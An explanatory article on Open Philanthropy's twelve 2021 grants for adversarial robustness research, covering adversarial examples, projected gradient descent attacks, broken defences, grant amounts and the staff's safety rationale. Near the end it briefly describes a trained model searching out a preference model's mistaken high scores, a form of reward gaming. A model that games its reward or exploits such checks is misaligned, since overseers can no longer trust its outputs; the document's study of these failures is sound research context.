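# Open Philanthropy's 2021 Grants to University Adversarial Robustness Laboratories

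## Adversarial examples, robustness research and Open Philanthropy

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, made at least twelve grants, totalling about $5.4 million, to university researchers who study how machine-learning models fail on hostile or unfamiliar inputs. The recipients worked at seven universities in the United States and one in Germany. Much of the field's earlier research concerned image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck", and the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

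### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make a neural network mislabel an image by making a change that a person would hardly notice. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so one unlucky training run could not explain the fault.

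The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether raising or lowering each colour value in an image would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then shifted every value in the direction that increased the error, by an amount equal to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

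Goodfellow and his colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain how so small a change can have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n values by ε, in whichever direction raises the total, and the weights have average size m. The total then rises by ε × m × n. With a shift of 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 100,000 input values, the total rises by 7, although no single value has changed visibly. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Other researchers had earlier guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. In one of the Goodfellow team's tests, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The shift in that test was much larger,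 a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

### Threat models

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust against. A threat model states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. They advise researchers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the whole model and understands the defence. Cryptographers follow the same rule because a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

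Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change an image. Image files commonly store each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, and a common limit on that scale is 8/255. The attacker may then raise or lower each original number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The attacker may change every number in the image at once, and may choose whether to raise or lower each one.

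Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone trying to get malware past a detector can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does the harm they intend. Carlini and his co-authors call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. They also point out that a model that passes the small-change test may still fail in more realistic conditions.

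### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on the worst altered inputs that can be found within the threat model. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already tried a version of it in 2014. The form that later researchers adopted comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Their objective, written for a limit ε on the change to each value, is:

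$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs from the data 𝒟. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss, L, grows as the model's answer gets worse. The alteration is δ, so x + δ is the altered image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in it. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted alteration of an image can cause. Training seeks the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

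That inner maximum is where the expense lies. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers each. Under a limit of 8/255 each number can take up to 17 values, so a single picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a figure about 3,780 digits long. Nobody can check them all. Mądry and his co-authors approximated the worst one with a search called projected gradient descent:

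1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in each value of the image.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10 they took seven such steps and then adjusted the parameters on the altered image. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which is roughly as much computation as one ordinary training update. With the update itself, that makes eight passes instead of one. The altered images also cannot be prepared once and stored, because the worst alteration changes as the parameters change. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), the CIFAR-10 training took about four days on one graphics processor.

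Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, cut the training time to six minutes with about the same measured robustness. They used a single attack step from a random starting point and general techniques for speeding up training. However, when they started the step from zero or made it too large, the model still labelled about 85% of unaltered images correctly but none under a stronger attack.

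The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the 8/255 limit. The same kind of network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points more. Mądry and colleagues called their result "still far from satisfactory".

The 45.8% is also an upper bound, because a better search might find harmful alterations that this one missed. Mądry and his co-authors had some reason to trust their search. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image the highest losses it found were similar. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Certified robustness, a proof that no alteration within the limit changes the model's output, would remove this uncertainty for a given image, but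 in 2020 the proofs guaranteed less robustness than adversarial training appeared to achieve.

### Distribution shift

Open Philanthropy's grants also covered failures caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. These failures can occur without an attacker. For example, a classifier trained on daytime street scenes may do badly at night. Researchers studying distribution shift usually measure a model's average performance under changed conditions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst input someone can construct.

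*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to synthetic distribution shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The researchers counted adversarial examples as synthetic shifts, along with added noise and simulated fog. Natural shifts involve only unmodified pictures, such as a second ImageNet test set that other researchers had collected to reproduce the first. The study tested 204 models in 213 conditions, and all the models classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

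Neighbouring frames of video, which look alike to a person, were a partial exception. On these, adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary test scores predicted, by an average of 6.7 points in one set of videos and 4.9 in another. But those ordinary scores were low to begin with, and for one common network design, Taori and colleagues found that the adversarially trained versions were less accurate on the video frames than the plain ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. A funder who wanted models to cope with both attack and change therefore could not assume that paying for work on one would achieve the other.

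### The state of the field in 2020

By 2020, researchers had spent years proposing defences that other researchers then broke. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues got past seven of the nine defences they examined from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting. Those seven had made the gradient useless for finding harmful alterations, but the alterations still existed and an attacker could find them by searching another way.

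The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. Nearly all were doing so by 2020, up from almost none in 2017, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected from leading conferences, mostly with simpler attacks than the original researchers had tried. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field. It does show that peer review and good-faith attempts by researchers to break their own defences were not enough to catch bad ones.

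In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but one of the models proved less robust than originally reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

Adversarial training was one of the few approaches that had withstood attacks, and it still has the same drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method continues to hold up under attack, but it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on clean inputs and does not protect against kinds of alteration outside the threat model used in training.

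### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017, but Good Ventures continued to provide most of the money. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation's director of communications wrote that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

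Open Philanthropy usually wrote in its records that it had "recommended" a grant, because its staff looked for and assessed the opportunities but the money was largely someone else's. It recommended over $200 million in 2020 and over $400 million in 2021, much of it for global health charities that GiveWell had selected. The $5.4 million for robustness research was a little over 1% of the 2021 total.

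Open Philanthropy made the robustness grants through its programme on Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence. It had funded work on AI safety since 2015, well before most large donors took an interest. The early-2025 version of the programme's web page gives the aim as research and strategic work to reduce risks and improve preparedness, with deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents as the main concerns. By then the programme had made more than 310 grants worth over $450 million, for policy work as well as technical research. In 2021 it was part of Open Philanthropy's Longtermism portfolio, a group of grants meant to raise the chance of a very long-lasting and good future.

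In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it at the time, listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness research among the AI programme's highlights of 2020 and described the research "as a means to improve AI safety". *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, named other AI grantees but left robustness out. The omission may mean nothing, since reviews like these pick a few examples. The pause in Open Philanthropy's impact evaluation work matters more to anyone who wants to know what the money achieved. Karnofsky wrote in the earlier review that the organisation had set this work aside for the time being, because of staff changes and a search for new causes, and expected no significant progress on it in 2021.

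Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) linked the change to its growing work with other donors, who supplied over $100 million in 2024, while its partnership with Good Ventures continued. The old name, chosen in 2014, also referred to the organisation's unusual openness. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but it said this practice "didn't scale well" as it grew. The organisation launched a new website with the new name, replacing the single shared grants database with a selection of featured grants for each programme, now called a fund.

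## The twelve grants: recipients, amounts and terms

Open Philanthropy published a short description of each robustness grant on its website, giving the amount, university, researcher and purpose, and usually the number of years. It usually also named the grant investigator, the Open Philanthropy employee who examined and recommended the grant. Good Ventures posted nearly identical text on its own site, including *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, which covers the grant to Robin Jia. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an outside copy of a database entry, reproduces Open Philanthropy's text on the grant to Shibani Santurkar.

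Every stated purpose ends with the same phrase, "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Recipient | University | Amount | Month in 2021 | Length | Investigators | Purpose, up to the shared phrase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January | 3 years | Olsson, Beckstead | "early-career research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | January or February | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey | "research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
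| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | January or February | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey | "research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | January or February | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey | "research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | January or February | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey | "research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
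| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | January or February | 3 years | Olsson, Beckstead | "early-career research … on robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Uncertain | 3 years | Olsson | "research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | August | 3 years | Olsson | "early-career research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
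| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August | 3 years | Olsson | "early-career research … on adversarial robustness" | Longterm Wiki |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August | 3 years | Not given | "early-career research … on adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization" | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August | Not given | Not given | "postdoctoral research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |
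| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | October | 3 years | Not given | "early-career research … on adversarial robustness" | Open Philanthropy |

Some of the months come from Open Philanthropy's later announcements. It dated the first grant to Xie's laboratory to January 2021 when it described a second, and it dated Raghunathan's to August 2021 in the same way. Open Philanthropy lists Schmidt's grant among its October 2021 awards. Kolter's appears to have come after the first group, but its month is uncertain.

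Catherine Olsson investigated at least nine of the twelve grants. Those nine were worth $4,236,584, or 79% of the money. In January and February she worked with Daniel Dewey on the four grants to professors and with Nick Beckstead on the two to early-career researchers. She was the only investigator for Kolter's grant and the two at Stanford. Open Philanthropy named no investigator for Raghunathan's or Schmidt's grant. The entry for Jia's grant is Good Ventures' version, which leaves out investigators, so it doesn't show who worked on that grant.

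The grants' stated purposes differ in only two places. Jia's includes out-of-distribution generalization, which means performing well on data unlike the training data. Brendel's has "robustness" without "adversarial". Open Philanthropy probably left the word out deliberately, because its list of grants to Tübingen also titles Brendel's grant "Robustness Research" and Hein's "Adversarial Robustness Research". These labels are a poor guide to what each person studied, though. Schmidt's mentions only adversarial robustness, but he had worked with Taori on natural distribution shifts.

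### Totals and shares

The six grants from January and February add up as follows:

$265,000 + $330,000 + $330,000 + $1,430,000 + $300,000 + $590,000 = $3,245,000

The other six were smaller on the whole:

$330,000 + $330,792 + $330,792 + $320,000 + $87,829 + $730,000 = $2,129,413

The twelve grants total $5,374,413, with 60% going to the first group. Mądry's grant was 27% of the total. The grants to Hein and Brendel at Tübingen came to $890,000, or 17%. Berkeley's three recipients together received 14%, as did Schmidt at Washington, and the two Stanford grants made up 12%. Carnegie Mellon and Southern California each received about 6%, and Santa Cruz received 5%.

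Eight of the twelve grants were between $265,000 and $331,000. The median of $330,000 is more typical than the mean of $448,000, because larger grants to Mądry, Schmidt and Brendel raised the average.

Open Philanthropy described six of the grants as supporting "early-career research" by a named person. These six totaled $2,566,584. Adding Raghunathan's postdoctoral grant brings the figure to $2,654,413, or 49% of the total. The six early-career grants averaged about $428,000, compared with $322,500 for the four professors other than Mądry. Schmidt's $730,000 was more than twice what Wagner, Song or Kolter received.

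The twelve robustness grants made up 8.4% of the $64,128,269 that Open Philanthropy granted for AI risks in 2021. That total is the answer the forecasting website Metaculus settled on for its question *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021).

That percentage is approximate because Open Philanthropy revised its records. It changed the amount of Raghunathan's grant in July 2023, long after the forecasting question was due to close, and did not publish the earlier figure with the new one. A larger revision affected the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported PhD students. Open Philanthropy described the 2021 class as four people receiving about $1,000,000, whereas Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists five people and $1,300,000. Open Philanthropy's July 2021 newsletter also mentioned four fellows, so five is probably the later count. A new search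 of the database could therefore give a different total for the year, but only a large correction would move the robustness share far from 8%.

The count of twelve also depends on what qualifies as robustness research. Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research* lists a $150,000 grant for work led by Gary McGraw, including a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning. The subject is close to robustness, but the Berryville Institute is not a university and Open Philanthropy called the work security research. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* lists $1,500,000 over three years to Percy Liang for safety and alignment research, more than any of the twelve grants. Open Philanthropy also gave David Krueger at Cambridge $250,000 over four years, but described the work only as machine-learning research. Counting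 the Berryville and Liang grants would raise the total to about $7.0 million.

The twelve grants seem to include every robustness award to MIT and Tübingen. Open Philanthropy listed seven grants connected with MIT, on subjects from pneumonia diagnostics to trends in AI, and only Mądry's was for robustness. For Tübingen, it listed only the two 2021 grants.

### What $330,000 could pay for

The median grant was $110,000 a year for three years. Open Philanthropy did not publish budgets for the twelve grants, but some of its other grants indicate roughly how many people a given amount can fund.

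In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $114,000 to pay "salaries and other costs for two graduate students" in Xie's laboratory, but did not state a period. If the money was for one year, each student cost $57,000, and $330,000 would pay for 5.8 student-years, or nearly two students for three years. If the $114,000 was for two years, $330,000 would pay for almost four students for three years.

The fellowship figures support the one-year reading. Sharing $1,000,000 among four students over five years comes to $50,000 per student per year, and Open Philanthropy's estimate accounted for tuition. At that rate, $330,000 would fund 6.6 student-years, or just over two students for three years.

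Supporting a researcher appears to have cost less at Toronto. According to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*, a December 2020 grant provided $520,000 over four years so that three students and a postdoctoral researcher could work with Chris Maddison. That is $32,500 per person per year. At that rate, $330,000 would cover about ten person-years. However, the grant was meant to "enable" their work, and other funders may have paid part of the cost.

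At $50,000 to $57,000 per student per year, one of the $330,000 grants could probably support two PhD students for three years, or perhaps three with other funding. That leaves little for computing, which is a constraint for anyone doing adversarial training. Mądry's $477,000 a year would cover eight or nine students, enough to run a sizeable research group.

Public grants of around $330,000 were ordinary for academic projects in the neighbouring field of computer security. Patringenaru (2018) reported that the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of academic computer science, had put $78.2 million into more than 225 new projects on computer security and privacy, an average of less than $348,000 each. A typical project probably received less than the average, because one of the projects was a large "center-scale" award. The grants may also have run for longer or shorter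 than Open Philanthropy's three years.

Government money was also available for adversarial robustness itself. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award* announced that DARPA would support six of the university's faculty members to study the security of machine learning. Herd (2020), in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*, put the amount slightly lower. On either figure, the award averaged over half a million dollars per faculty member and was nearly 60% as large as Open Philanthropy's twelve grants combined.

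Public funders already supported this field when Open Philanthropy made its grants. An established professor may have used the grant instead of applying to one of them, or to add students to a laboratory that would have done similar work anyway. The money seems more likely to have changed what a newly appointed researcher could do, since that person had fewer other grants to draw on. Outsiders would need the laboratories' budgets to check either guess.

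### The recipients' positions and ties

Open Philanthropy described five of the recipients as professors: Mądry, Wagner, Song, Hein and Kolter. Wagner and Song were known for their work in computer security, where researchers routinely plan for a capable attacker. Dark Reading's *David Wagner* lists systems security and program analysis among his interests. Song had won a MacArthur Fellowship, and her work ranged from software security to cryptography. Hein came from machine learning theory and, according to the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein*, holds a professorship endowed by the engineering company Bosch.

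Mądry's doctoral thesis at MIT solved long-standing problems in algorithms for graphs (networks of points and links), according to MIT News. He then spent a year at Microsoft Research and three years teaching in Lausanne before returning to MIT, where he took up adversarial examples. By March 2023 he held a named chair and directed the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, according to *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023).

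The other seven were at earlier stages. Tsipras and Santurkar were postdoctoral researchers at Stanford, and Raghunathan was one at Berkeley. Xie, Jia and Schmidt were new faculty members, still recruiting their first students. According to his biography in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Brendel had led a team at the Tübingen AI Center since 2018 and a group on robust machine learning since 2020, with support from Germany's Emmy Noether programme for junior group leaders. The grants went to universities with well-known laboratories, but most of the named recipients did not run such a laboratory.

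This affects what $330,000 could pay for. For Kolter, it added to the other funding of an existing group. Tsipras and Santurkar had no laboratories of their own, and much of the $110,264 each had per year may have gone to their own salaries. Raghunathan's $87,829 is consistent with about one year of postdoctoral funding, although Open Philanthropy did not state the grant's length.

Many of the recipients already knew one another's work from the inside. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras were three of the five researchers behind the 2017 paper on adversarial training. Santurkar wrote *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) with Mądry, Tsipras and three others, as the reading list in Stats 385's *Machine Learning* shows. These four received:

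$1,430,000 + $730,000 + $330,792 + $330,792 = $2,821,584

That is 52.5% of the total. Brendel had also worked with Mądry, on Tramèr's 2020 study of adaptive attacks. Including Brendel would bring the share to 63%.

Such a concentration has an innocent explanation. The field was young and a few groups had produced much of its best-known work, so a funder looking for strong researchers would have kept finding the same people. Funding former collaborators at different universities can also spread a line of research beyond its original laboratory. But people who have worked together for years may share assumptions about which problems matter, and half the money would then depend on those assumptions being right.

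Some recipients were known for finding flaws in defences, which limits this risk somewhat. Wagner had worked with Athalye on obfuscated gradients, and Hein with Croce on their fixed set of attacks. Some researchers worked on both defence and attack, including Mądry, who was known for a defence and had also contributed to Tramèr's study.

### When Open Philanthropy decided on the grants

Karnofsky counted "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among the work of 2020, but the earliest of the twelve is from January 2021. He described the purpose of the grants he counted in the same words as the 2021 descriptions.

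A newsletter that Open Philanthropy (2021) sent on 15 July 2021 helps to explain this. It covered news from April, May and June, including the publication of Karnofsky's review, so the review came out at least a month after the January and February grants. The newsletter also announced the grants to MIT and Tübingen, so Open Philanthropy could publicise an award months after its recorded date.

Most likely, the staff investigated and chose the first six grants in 2020, and the recorded dates mark a later step such as final approval or payment. Karnofsky could then fairly include them in that year's work. He may also have applied the year-end cutoff loosely and counted grants that were complete by the time he wrote.

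There is little sign of a separate set of robustness grants from 2020, though he may have meant one. Toronto's grant came in December 2020, but its purpose was "understanding, predicting, and controlling machine learning systems". Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley received $1,111,000 for students to work on robustness, among other subjects, but Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates that grant to December 2019. A single grant would also not fit his phrase "a number of grants".

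If the staff chose the first six grants in 2020, they had allocated 60% of the money before 2021 began. Comparisons with the 2021 budget would then mix decisions from two years, although the 8.4% share is still correct by the recorded dates.

### Terms that Open Philanthropy did not publish

Open Philanthropy published the length of eleven grants but almost nothing else about the grants' terms. It did not release the researchers' proposals or say what they had promised to do by when. It also did not say whether they had to report on their progress, whether later payments depended on earlier results, or whether papers had to acknowledge the money. Private agreements with the universities may have covered some or all of this.

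Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the robustness grants, even Mądry's $1.43 million grant, lack the detail it gave for others in the same programme. For the fellowship, it gave the number of applicants, 397, and the qualities it had looked for, such as technical knowledge and careful reasoning. It listed three pieces of work for the Berryville Institute and said how many people the Toronto grant would support. For Liang's grant, it said it hoped to "build a pipeline for younger researchers" in AI alignment.

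Open Philanthropy did not disclose which candidates it considered, or whether it invited proposals openly, approached particular researchers or turned anyone down. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether Mądry and his former co-authors received half the money because they came out ahead of other candidates or because the staff already knew them.

The missing proposals also make the results hard to judge. A recipient who moved from image classifiers to language models may have followed the plan or abandoned it. Open Philanthropy's only public standard for the work was adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety, which was broad enough to cover most of what these researchers were already doing.

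## Why Open Philanthropy paid for robustness research

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any reasoning for the 2021 robustness grants beyond the phrase "as a means to improve AI safety". Its staff explained their thinking more fully in the record of another grant, advice to fellowship applicants, a talk, and an interview. These sources suggest that the staff expected powerful AI systems to receive inputs nobody had prepared them for, and wanted talented machine-learning researchers to start working on such problems. Applying either motive to the 2021 grants is an inference, and it is safest for the grants that Daniel Dewey or Catherine Olsson investigated, because both had spoken publicly about robustness.

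### The Boneh and Tramèr gift and the fellowship advice

The closest thing to an explanation of the 2021 grants is the record of an earlier $100,000 gift to Stanford. It supported machine-learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr, who led the 2020 study of adaptive attacks. Open Philanthropy made the gift because its staff considered Tramèr a very strong student, expected excellent security work to be very important for AI safety, and thought more funding for such areas would move the field in a good direction, calling this gift "a small nudge".

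Only the second reason concerns what the research might discover. Open Philanthropy added that security research probes the "worst-case performance" of models, and it considered this a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general. It didn't explain how a better-defended image classifier would help with a far more capable system. Dewey investigated this gift and later worked on the 2021 grants to Mądry, Wagner, Song and Hein, so Open Philanthropy probably made those four grants for similar reasons.

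In its advice to applicants for its AI fellowship, Open Philanthropy defined AI alignment as the problem of creating systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even when they become much more capable than their designers. It listed three kinds of promising research: reward learning, which means teaching a system goals that are too complex to write down; interpretability, which means making a model's inner workings understandable; and reliability. The robustness grants fit the third category almost exactly. Open Philanthropy warned that a system in use will probably encounter situations outside its training data, or inputs designed to manipulate it, and "may perform arbitrarily poorly" on them. The harm would grow as AI systems gained influence.

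The advice mentions Anthropic, an AI company launched in 2021, so this version dates from the year of the grants or later. Open Philanthropy described the topics as examples and drew them partly from advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford.

### What the grant investigators had said

Olsson had worked on adversarial examples herself. In 2018 she was an engineer on Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, an AI research group. In the interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), she said adversarial examples were evidence that current systems do not learn the concepts people hope they will. If powerful systems resembled current ones, she said, researchers would have to fix this first. She thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would defeat a real system by slightly changing every pixel, but she called the small-change case a valuable "toy problem" for working out definitions and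 methods.

Two months earlier, Olsson and five co-authors had proposed a contest without the small-change limit in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Models would have to tell birds from bicycles without ever making a confident mistake. A model could decline to answer when unsure, but it had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers would receive the whole model and could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed was a bird or a bicycle. One confident wrong answer would defeat the model, and the first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues said a guarantee against confident mistakes would help prevent accidents as well as attacks, a link to AI safety that the grant descriptions leave out.

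They planned a warm-up round with three existing attacks. Brendel had helped devise one, and Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had helped devise another, which rotated and shifted images. Olsson therefore knew the work of four later recipients more than two years before Open Philanthropy funded them.

In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey used the altered panda to introduce misalignment, the risk that people can't make influential AI systems reliably pursue what their operators intend. He called the picture a good simple example but "not a full picture" of the problem. He named reward learning and reliability as the two priorities for technical research. He worried about reliability because developers train a system in a limited range of situations and then use it in a world that may be changing quickly, partly because of AI.

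Nick Beckstead, who worked on the grants to Xie and Brendel, trained as a philosopher and managed science and machine-learning grants at Open Philanthropy. He does not seem to have published anything on robustness.

### From adversarial examples to AI safety

None of these documents sets out the whole case for robustness research as AI safety work. Put together, they imply an argument like this:

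1. Capable AI systems will meet inputs unlike their training data, including some that people design to mislead them.
2. Even rare failures could be severe once such systems have enough influence.
3. Adversarial examples let researchers produce and measure failures of this kind now.
4. The methods and researchers that come out of this work will be useful for more capable systems later.

Few people would dispute step 1. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrated it with stop signs. A car should recognize a sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Driving models still failed on unusual road scenes in 2021, even after training on petabytes of driving data.

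Step 2 depends on how much a system controls and how often it acts. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, and shares lost a trillion dollars of value within minutes. Andrew Critch, a researcher on existential risk from AI, worked out how reliable a system must be if it acts very often. Suppose AI systems carry out some operation a million times and a single failure would be disastrous. To be even 55% sure of avoiding disaster, people need each operation to be about 99.99994% safe:

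$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$$

Ordinary testing can hardly establish such a low failure rate. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would need about five million independent trials that resembled real use, with no failures. Deliberately searching for failures can expose an unsafe system much sooner, which is a good reason for safety researchers to study attacks. A search that finds nothing proves much less, as the broken defences of 2018 and 2020 had shown.

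Some dangerous failures would not be rare, however, because a system that has learned the wrong goal may do the wrong thing consistently. Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer whom Wiblin interviewed alongside Olsson, divided the safety problem into giving a system the right objective and making it pursue that objective robustly. His team was putting more effort into the first. Open Philanthropy's fellowship advice also separated reward learning from reliability, so its staff presumably expected robustness research to solve only part of the problem.

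### Whether small changes are the right test

Researchers in the field had criticised step 3. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, who had made small-change attacks famous, was a co-author.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished attackers by what they are free to submit:

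- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker starts from a given input and must alter it undetectably.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker may alter a given input visibly, but must keep its content.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that has the required content or function, such as malware that still works.
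- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

Many defence papers assumed an attacker who could make only invisible changes, but real attackers often have more freedom. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes to see the fight for free. Software that resists only invisible changes would not stop these streams.

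Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers that claimed to improve security, but they accepted that researchers might study small changes for other reasons. Open Philanthropy could therefore give Olsson's answer, that small changes are a convenient test of whether a model has learned the right concepts. That answer works only if models that resist small changes also fail less often in other ways, and Taori and colleagues had already found little sign of this for most natural changes. Step 3 is the weakest in the argument because, although adversarial examples let researchers produce and measure one kind of failure, there was little evidence that reducing it would reduce the rare failures in step 2.

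Open Philanthropy had shown some interest in a broader approach. In a separate contract, it paid $2,351 towards the technology costs of Jacob Steinhardt and three others, who were studying robustness to "unforeseen adversaries". It expected this to speed up progress on worst-case robustness. Nothing in the 2021 grant descriptions requires or excludes similar work.

Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues accepted that simplified problems can help a field progress, but warned researchers not to concentrate too much on any one of them. They recommended studying visible attacks and attacks the defender has not seen in advance. They also suggested, as a possibility for research, that training a system against the worst environments an adversary could construct might help it cope with unusual events.

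A better case for step 3 doesn't depend on a human attacker. Ziegler included "optimization pressure from other parts of the system" among the things a safe system must withstand. He and his colleagues were training one model to predict which behaviour people would prefer, then a second to score well on those predictions. The second model in effect searches for whatever the first will rate highly, including behaviour the first rates highly by mistake.

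A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the first model gives its top score by mistake to one answer in every thousand. Someone who picks an answer at random will get a bad one 0.1% of the time. If the second model generates 5,000 independent answers and looks for the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is a mistake of this kind is:

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

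The search is almost certain to find an error that would otherwise be rare. Adversarial training targets this kind of error. Open Philanthropy may have had this in mind when it wrote in the fellowship advice that reliability failures would be especially harmful if they led a system to learn the wrong objective.

### Whether the work would carry over

Step 4 assumes that later systems will resemble current ones. Open Philanthropy stated this assumption in the fellowship advice, where it chose topics by imagining that developers would build powerful AI with "the same general methodologies" in common use at the time. Olsson's case for robustness also depended on this assumption.

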